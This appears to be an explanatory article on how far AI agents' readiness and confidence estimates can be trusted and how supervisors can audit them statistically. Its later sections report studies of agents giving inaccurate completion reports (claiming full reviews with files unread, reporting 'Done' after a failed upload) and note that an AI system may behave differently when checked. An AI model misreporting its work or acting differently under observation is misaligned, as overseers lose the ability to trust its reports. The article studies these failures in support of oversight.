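Suppose the agent has an even chance of guessing the right name, succeeds 90% of the time with it, and always fails without it. Its readiness is then 0.5 × 90% = 45%. A supervisor who supplies the name doubles the agent's readiness to 90% without changing its capability. A success rate from past tasks would not show that the name was missing. The finished patch did not show this either. A reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance of success because the code looked sound, but the patch failed.

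Readiness also differs from confidence in single steps. If a task has 20 independent steps and each has a 97% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If the steps are not independent, the same step figures allow a wide range:

$$1 - 20 \times 0.03 = 0.40 \;\le\; P(\text{all 20 succeed}) \;\le\; 0.97$$

The upper limit applies when all the steps succeed or fail together, and the lower limit applies when no two failures occur in the same attempt. An agent may also repair an early mistake and complete the task even though a step failed.

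Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents' failures compounded over a series of requests, but that the agents also repaired some of their mistakes. They gave ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code that the agent had left behind. The agents failed about 3% to 6% of requests, which compounds to a success rate of 29% to 54% over 20 requests. Depending on the model, they actually completed 28% to 56% of the chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. Because of the repairs, they ended with fully working code more often, in 39% to 67% of attempts.

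*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole task will succeed, rather than converting its confidence in individual steps into a readiness estimate. Long tasks have many valid routes, so it is often unclear what would make a single step correct.

A person or organisation decides whether an agent has permission to act. An agent may have a 99% chance of deleting a customer database successfully and still have no authority to do it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses "readiness" more broadly, to include evidence about compliance and governance, but it also treats capability as only one input to the decision to deploy.

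### Can I do this, should I continue, is it done?

The value of a readiness estimate depends on the decision it informs. If a finished task is worth $100 and an attempt costs $40 in computing and staff time, starting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%. Once the agent has spent $30, finishing the attempt costs only another $10, so continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%.

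In this example, an agent whose estimate has fallen from 50% to 30% should therefore continue. Continuing has an expected value of $30 − $10 = $20, while a fresh attempt at 50% would be worth $50 − $40 = $10. Falling confidence is a reason to stop only if it drops below the threshold for the remaining work or if another option has become better.

A supervisor who asks an agent "Is it done?" is asking both whether the agent has attempted everything in the request and whether the result is right. An agent can be correct that it attempted everything and still be wrong about the result.

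### One hundred coding tasks, estimated at each stage

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported results for 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The tasks required changes to about four files on average. Three models attempted them, and separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt.

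Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the project's files but could not run or change any code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a second version of the final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Mean estimate (AUROC in brackets) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
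| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Tasks actually solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

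Every model overestimated its success by a wide margin, both before and after the work. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could vary little from one task to another.

Confidence fell during the work by nearly the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the fall is weak evidence that the models were noticing trouble. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). At the three-quarter mark, Claude's mean estimate was 10 points too low, and its AUROC was only 0.52, so a supervisor who stopped the attempts with the lowest estimates would have done little better than one who stopped attempts at random. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose to 0.64 from the halfway point.

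For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. However, 100 tasks are too few to establish that the earlier estimates were better. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four intervals include 0.50, so the estimates may not separate successes from failures at all, although the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

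### The effect of looking for bugs

Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced the mean estimate for every model. In one case, a patch meant to make an online library catalogue return a new identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that a later piece of code would still leave the identifier out.

A lower average estimate can come about in two ways. The reviewer may lower its estimates mainly for faulty patches, which adds information. Or it may lower all of them by the same amount, which improves calibration only because they were too high to begin with. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two by measuring the drop on good and bad patches:

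| | Drop on patches that worked | Drop on patches that failed | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.42 to 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.66 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.37 to 0.24 |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for correct and incorrect patches alike, but they were still 26 points too high on average. Platt scaling, which fits the size of the correction to known outcomes, reduced the ECE to 0.01. That low ECE is little evidence that the estimates are useful, because with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated estimates must be close to the overall success rate of 35% for most patches. An ECE that low on 100 tasks also suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks, so the error would probably be larger on new ones.

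For Gemini and Claude, the larger drop on failed patches suggests that looking for bugs added information that recalibration could not have provided, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23.

A supervisor who relied on agreement among the three models would usually have been misled. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure, with 50% as the dividing line, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

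### How sensible decisions can lose money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All the models were overconfident, although most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models did not generally give more accurate estimates, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

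In a second experiment, the models received 512 sequences of nine contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of any contract it had accepted before seeing the next one. The researchers used two kinds of task, those that all the original models could solve and those that none could. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of the two kinds, so half of the contracts were winnable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while a perfect predictor would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

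GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts despite its losses, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half of them, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious, but it was still overconfident and no better at telling winnable contracts from the others.

The models' decisions were nearly always consistent with their estimates. With a stated chance of success *q*, the expected profit from accepting is

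$$q \times 1 - (1-q) \times 1 = 2q - 1$$

To maximise average profit, a model should accept a contract whenever *q* is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that each model behaved as if it had a threshold, which could vary with its profits so far, and that its choices were close to those of someone who dislikes risk and maximises expected benefit. Such a threshold also explains why a small change in confidence could have a large effect. A model that accepts contracts only above 80% would accept all of them if its estimates were 85%, and none if they were 75%.

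Such decisions lose money when the estimates are wrong. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex accepted the 100 tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues on these terms, based on its mean estimate of 73%. Its expected profit would be 2 × 0.73 − 1 = $0.46 per task. With a true success rate of 35%, it would lose $0.30 per task. The rule for accepting tasks is sound, so a supervisor would need to correct only the estimates.

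The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, with the estimate first, which weakens the evidence for rationality. A model may have chosen a decision to fit the number it had just written, and its decisions might follow its estimates less closely if nobody asked for a number.

### Estimates during long tasks

A third experiment by Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of problems from real software projects. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each task and gave a new estimate after each call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas confidence fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. That study used a separate agent to watch the work instead of having the working agent rate itself, which may explain part of the difference.

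The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative at first and then less so. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which opened a gap between these and the tasks they failed. Confidence then rose slowly on the failed tasks too, and the gap narrowed. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimate for only four of the ten models.

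*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) found a more useful signal, but only at the end of the task. It tested five models that answered difficult questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no signal, including token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way, every signal's average was still below 0.70, but stated confidence reached 0.85 once the agent had its final answer.

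The proposed reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches. Then it found the page of Francis Bartels, its confidence rose to 95%, and it answered correctly. A supervisor who stopped the agent at 55% would never have seen that answer. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one such change of direction. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome.

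Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening midway. This advice may not suit coding agents, whose final reviews were much less informative in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. An agent asked to identify a person can check a name against every clue in the question, whereas a coding agent cannot see the hidden tests that will decide whether its patch works. Waiting until the end also doesn't help if an earlier step could do irreversible harm.

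### How tools change confidence

Agents rely on tools, and the kind of tool may affect how confident they are. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. They looked only at questions that it got wrong in every condition, and measured its average confidence in those wrong answers:

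| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, factual questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Web search, questions needing several facts | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Running code, competition mathematics (2024) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Running code, general mathematics | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code made it less confident in them, though its confidence was still very high, at 0.87. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. However, the search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference.

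They then tried to train better confidence into search agents. The combined reward that Damani and colleagues had used for single answers worked badly for the smallest model: on factual questions its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under that reward, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns nothing, exactly like a wrong answer with the same confidence. The replacement guarantees that right answers always earn more:

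$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 46% and ECE was 0.30, so the model kept its accuracy but gave up much of the gain in calibration. The two weights also matter. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states

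$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}$$

This equals *p* only if β₁ = β₂. A larger β₁ would reward overconfidence. The experiments covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they do not show how tools affect the confidence of leading systems.

### Newer models and claims that work is done

Newer models are not all overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) had agents rebuild programs from their behaviour and documentation, then estimate their own scores from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

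These are estimates of the share of tests passed, not probabilities of success. Opus 5 also scored 96.8% overall, which left it little room to overestimate its score. On one very hard program, both newer models gave themselves about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5, so their estimates reflected that the work had gone badly but understated how badly.

Readiness can also depend on a deadline. In the main experiment, agents forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them. The forecasts were usually too long, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor who relied on them would often withhold tasks the agent could have finished in time.

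Most agents end a task by reporting that it is done, without giving a numerical confidence estimate. Several studies from 2026 found such reports unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a real session in which a developer asked an agent to check that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete, but a missing database column made the feature fail as soon as the developer used it.

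Some reports are accurate about the steps but wrong about the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the change request it was supposed to update had not changed. A separate check can catch such errors when the requirements are easy to list. In *StructAgent* (2026), a checking module rejected an agent's claim that a spreadsheet was complete, because the agent had filled only 8 of 21 required cells.

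Checking finished code is harder. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, and the models were correct 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Yet the agents could often repair mistakes they had not noticed. Without feedback, they fixed 8% to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request. When told only that verification had failed, they fixed 28% to 60%.

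### Robots that simulate their own performance

Many robots plan with an explicit model of their surroundings, so they can estimate their readiness for a task by simulating it first. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework from Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, divides a robot's self-assessment into five factors: whether the robot has interpreted the task correctly, whether its model of the world is valid, how good its planning method is, what outcomes it predicts, and how it has performed before.

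For the expected outcomes, the operator first sets the worst result that would still be acceptable, *R\**. The robot then simulates its plan many times and records the result *R* of each run. The simplest readiness signal is the share of runs in which *R* is at least *R\**. The framework's outcome assessment also takes account of how far the results lie from the limit. It compares the average surplus *U* with the average shortfall *L*:

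$$U = E[\max(R - R^*, 0)], \qquad L = E[\max(R^* - R, 0)]$$

Dividing *U* − *L* by *U* + *L* gives a score between −1 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot simulates 1,000 trips, arriving 2 minutes before the deadline in 900 of them and 30 minutes late in the other 100. Its readiness is 90%, but *U* is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes and *L* is 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the score is −1.2/4.8 = −0.25. An operator who cares only about being on time should use the readiness estimate, while one who pays for every minute of delay should give more weight to the score.

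Simulation cannot reveal an error in the model it uses. If the robot's map shows an open door that is in fact locked, all 1,000 simulated trips may succeed, but the real one will fail. The framework therefore assesses the model's validity separately. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) extended the idea to deciding whether to continue a task. The robot compares what it observes with what its model predicted, and repeats the outcome assessment when the two differ by more than a set amount.

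### Handing back control in time

A robot or car that is no longer ready may need its operator to take over, but even a correct warning can come too late. If the warning comes *L* seconds before the system reaches its limit and the operator needs *T* seconds to take over, the handover can work only when *T* ≤ *L*.

The time drivers need to take over from an automated car varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to respond to a takeover request when watching the road and 6.1 seconds when occupied with another task. The slowest response took more than 25 seconds.

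At that speed, a car travels about 31 metres per second. If it recognises that it cannot handle a roadworks site 150 metres ahead, the driver has 4.8 seconds to take over. The signal is correct, but more than half of the occupied drivers in the experiment would have responded too late. Real drivers might react faster, because the requests in the experiment were not urgent. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found shorter takeover times in more urgent situations and longer ones when drivers were using a handheld device.

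Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take hold of the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after a period of automated driving. A system that measures only the first response will therefore underestimate how much warning the driver needs.

An automated driving system has to estimate whether it can keep driving for as long as a handover takes, and it should plan for slow drivers as well as typical ones. If 5% of drivers need more than 15 seconds to take over, a 15-second warning will be too short for them, so the car also needs a safe response that does not depend on the driver. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver generally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping.

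A coding agent can often wait for its supervisor without causing harm, so a slow takeover usually only delays the work. But a slow takeover can do harm during an operation that cannot safely stop halfway, such as moving a live database, so the supervisor needs the "not ready" signal before the operation begins.

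## When human supervisors can verify a signal

A supervisor who receives an estimate in time to act on it still needs a reason to believe it, and the outcome of a single case rarely provides one. For example, the failure of the patch rated at 92% did not show that the rating was too high, because one outcome can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%.

One failure is still some evidence that a 92% rating is too high. It is about eight times as likely if patches with this rating work 35% of the time as if they work 92% of the time (0.65/0.08). A long record is much more informative. If an agent rates 100 patches at 92% and is calibrated, about 92 should work, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If only 80 work, the result is more than four standard deviations too low, which chance can't plausibly explain.

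A supervisor can therefore verify only a claim about a group of cases, such as "patches that this agent rates near 92% work about 92% of the time". A record can test such a claim if seven conditions hold:

| Condition | Problem if it fails |
|---|---|
| Outcomes become known | There is nothing to compare the estimates with |
| They become known in time to matter | The record describes a system no longer in use |
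| The checker can recognise a right answer | The record contains false outcomes |
| There are enough cases | Chance could explain the result |
| The signal does not determine which cases people check | The record leaves out the cases that nobody checked |
| Conditions stay the same | Past results may not carry over |
| The system does not behave differently when checked | The checked cases do not represent the others |

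### Missing, late and mistaken outcomes

Some outcomes never become known. If a supervisor cancels a database migration because the agent's readiness estimate was 40%, nobody learns whether the migration would have worked.

Other outcomes arrive too late to verify the current model's signal. If faults in merged patches take six months to appear and the developer replaces the model every three months, the agent will be running on a model two versions newer by the time the supervisor has a record for the first. Automated tests finish within minutes, but a record based on them shows how well the signal predicts passing the tests, and a patch that passes can still fail in use.

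Outcomes can also be wrong. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts and *b* the share of good outputs that the checker rejects. The success rate in the record is then

$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If 70% of patches work and the checker accepts all of those and half of the faulty ones, the recorded success rate will be 85%. A signal that averages 85% would then look calibrated, although it is 15 points too high. Collecting more cases would make the recorded rate more precise but would not remove the error.

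A supervisor who knows *a* and *b* can correct the record:

$$p = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

Here that gives 0.35/0.5 = 70%. An expert has to judge some of the same outputs again to measure *a* and *b*. The correction works badly when the checker is weak. If the checker is right only 53% of the time, like the models Cuadron and Gupta tested, 1 − *a* − *b* is about 0.06, so the correction would multiply any sampling error in the record by about 17.

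### How many cases are enough

Suppose a supervisor wants to show that a system's error rate is below *e*. If the true rate were *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

For an error rate below 1%, this means about 300 audited cases without an error. If errors do turn up, the supervisor needs more cases to support the same claim:

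| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% | 300 cases | 470 | 630 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 3,000 cases | 4,700 | 6,300 |

A system that meets the permitted error rate can still fail a test that allows no errors in 300 cases. If the permitted rate is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the system has only a 22% chance of passing. Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that military systems may need thousands of simulated missions or test cases before commanders can be confident in their safety-critical functions.

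Estimating a success rate takes fewer cases than ruling out rare errors. To place a rate *p* within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a 90% success rate takes about 138 cases for a margin of five points and about 860 for a margin of two. Rates near the middle vary more by chance, so a 50% success rate takes about 384 cases for a five-point margin. A supervisor who wants a five-point margin in each of ten confidence bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, needs roughly 2,600 cases in total.

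These figures assume independent cases, but patches from the same project may succeed or fail together. If 300 patches come from 30 projects, ten from each, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is only as informative as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent patches.

### Selective labels

Many organisations save time by reviewing only low-confidence outputs, so they have no record of whether the high-confidence outputs were correct. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

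Suppose an agent produces 1,000 patches and gives 800 of them a 90% chance of working and the other 200 a 50% chance. Reviewers check only the 200 and find that 100 work. The 50% rating looks calibrated, but the reviewers have no evidence about the 90% rating, which is the one that lets patches through unchecked. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and continuing to review only the patches rated 50% would not narrow that range.

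Reviewers can solve this with an audit sample, a set of cases chosen at random regardless of confidence. Suppose they also check 80 of the 800 high-rated patches and find that 60 work. The success rate for high-rated patches is then about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 84%, so the 90% rating is too high.

The reviewers can't simply pool their 280 checks to get the overall success rate, because they checked every low-rated patch but only one in ten of the others. Each audited high-rated patch has to stand for ten:

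| Rating | Patches | Checked | Found to work | Weight | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 160 | | 700 |

The weighted estimate is 70%, while pooling the checks would give 160/280, or 57%. In general, if πᵢ is the probability that case *i* gets checked and *oᵢ* is its outcome, the estimate is

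$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{o_i}{\pi_i}$$

The method works only if every case has some chance of being checked and the supervisor knows that chance. If a team exempts its "trusted" tasks from audits, no weighting of the audited tasks can reveal the success rate of the exempt ones. A small audit can also miss rare errors. If 1% of the high-rated patches were faulty, a supervisor who checked 80 of them would find no fault 45% of the time.

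When an agent signals low readiness, the task never starts, so supervisors can't see whether the agent would have succeeded. To find out, a supervisor can let the agent attempt a random sample of these tasks on an isolated copy of the system, where a failure does no harm.

### Detecting changed conditions

Even a large, unbiased record may not apply to new conditions. A target-recognition system that works in clear weather may fail in fog, and Browne and Bailey warn that a prototype can pass a realistic demonstration but fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), just changing the surface form of questions from a standard multiple-choice test lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. If the models' stated confidence was calibrated on the original questions and stayed the same on the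 altered ones, it would be 7 points too high on average.

Supervisors can detect some changes, such as a shift in the mix of tasks, without waiting for outcomes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of bug fixes and 60% of new features. If the share of new features in its work rises from 20% to 50%, its overall success rate falls from 88% to 77.5%. The supervisor can predict this new rate by counting the requests of each kind and applying the success rates from the old record.

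But if an update to a software library lowers the success rate on bug fixes to 80%, the requests may look the same as before. Supervisors can detect the problem only from new outcomes, so they have to continue the audits after deployment.

Suppose a supervisor audits 50 random cases a week from a system that normally succeeds 90% of the time, and investigates whenever ten or more fail. If the success rate stays at 90%, this causes a false alarm about once every 40 weeks. If the rate drops to 80%, the alarm comes after about two weeks on average, and if it drops to 85%, after about five.

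A running total can detect small but lasting drops sooner. With *xₜ* for the number of failures in week *t*, the supervisor might compute

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 6)$$

and investigate when the total exceeds 7. Weeks with 8, 7, 9 and 8 failures give totals of 2, 3, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes in the fourth week, although no single week had ten failures. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

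### READY

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these conditions into a procedure for deciding whether an organisation can deploy an agent. The procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), tests the agent together with its human reviewers, since a system that is right 80% of the time may be acceptable if reviewers can find and correct enough of its errors.

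The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tried the procedure on audits of hospital records. In one type of case, the agent has to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard, and gives a verdict with a confidence percentage. The verdict can be yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".

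Each of 16 systems handled the same 750 cases. The researchers recorded each verdict, the system's stated confidence in it, and whether it matched a reference verdict. Every case had a reference verdict, so selective labels were not a problem at this stage.

**Choosing the cheapest adequate policy.** The researchers used a random half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold τ for each system. The organisation would accept verdicts at or above τ and send the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the share accepted, *a* the success rate among accepted verdicts and *a*ₕ the success rate of human review, the reliability of the combined system is

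$$R(\tau) = c(\tau)\,a(\tau) + \bigl(1-c(\tau)\bigr)\,a_h$$

If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold that meets the target is the one that sends the fewest cases to review. The target in the main comparison was 76%, but the researchers required 81% when choosing the threshold, because a threshold that looks best on one sample usually does worse on the next.

The researchers then fixed the threshold and tested the policy on the other 375 cases, which had been held out. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. A system that fails can't be retested on the same cases with an adjusted threshold.

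For example, Claude Sonnet 5's threshold accepted 264 of the 375 verdicts, of which about 84% were right, with a lower confidence bound of 79.5%. Assuming clinicians resolve 90% of the other cases correctly, the lower bound for the combined system is 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%, so Sonnet 5 qualified.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
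|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review, mainly because its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.60 versus 0.68). GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was above the target, but by too little to rule out chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs contained only five different confidence values, and none gave a usable threshold.

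Better discrimination did not always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better AUROC, but its review rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen needed more review because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required.

The main weakness is the 90% success rate for human review, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. Reviewers get the cases with the lowest confidence, which are probably harder than average. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would qualify only if they were right at least 89% of the time. Across all the targets tested, lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review from 53% to 76%.

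Qualification also applies only to the tested conditions. An organisation can recalculate from the existing records if it changes its target or its assumption about reviewers, but it has to rerun the test if it changes the agent, the tools or the kind of case. Once the system is in use, accepted verdicts have no reference answers, so the organisation needs an audit sample to find out whether the system still meets its target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend continued monitoring but leave its design to others.

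### Repeated trials and Humanity's First Exam

Each system in the READY study attempted each case once. With single attempts, a score of 98% could come from a system that fails every question 2% of the time or from one that always fails the same 2% of questions. In the first case, asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all the errors. In the second, it would remove none, but the supervisor could learn which questions not to give the system.

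*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The strictest score gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all 16 times correctly, with four attempts at each version.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but only 85.8% of families on average when every attempt had to succeed.

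*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and solved 92.4% of families every time. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have solved only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of families every time. Its errors were therefore concentrated in a few families, where it was wrong on roughly 30% of attempts. A supervisor who knew which families these were could check those answers and accept most of the others.

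The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so these figures do not show how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to stop developers from training models on them, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

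Supervisors can also check a readiness signal by having the agent attempt the same task repeatedly. If it succeeds in 12 of 16 independent attempts, a readiness estimate of 75% fits the record, but 99% does not. After four successes in four attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, and after 16 in 16 it could be as low as 83%. Repetition does not help in the same way with a confidence signal about a finished patch, because each new attempt produces a different patch.

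### Work that the supervisor cannot judge

Sometimes nobody available can tell whether an answer is right, such as when a supervisor receives a long safety argument in an unfamiliar field. The supervisor can still check whether the system's answers are consistent with one another.

Supervisors can check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent without knowing the outcome. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that a migration will preserve all the data and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that some data will be lost. These should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong, and the two errors total at least 20 points. Similarly, an agent should never give a project a higher chance of finishing by June than by December of the same year.

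Contradictions can also give a minimum error rate. Suppose a system judges 200 safety arguments as sound or unsound, then judges them again with the sections in a different order, and reverses its verdict on 30. One verdict in each of those 30 pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 400 verdicts, or 7.5%, are wrong. The error rate could be as high as 92.5%, because consistency checks alone cannot show whether the system was wrong both times on the other 170 arguments.

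Consistency is necessary for a trustworthy signal, but not sufficient. A system that assigns 50% to both "yes" and "no" on every question passes a consistency test, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but its estimates contain no information. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing methods to language models, also treats consistency and validity as separate parts of checking a test.

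A supervisor can learn more about a system's accuracy by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, such as safety arguments with an error inserted by an expert. If the system finds 45 of 50 planted errors, it detects about 90% of errors of that kind. But natural errors may be harder to find, and the system may recognise the planted ones as a test.

### Different behaviour under checking and misreporting

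An AI system may behave differently when it is being checked. A supervisor can guard against this by choosing the audit sample at random after the work is complete. The system then can't treat the audited cases differently, because nothing distinguishes them while it is working. Tests in artificial environments lack this protection.

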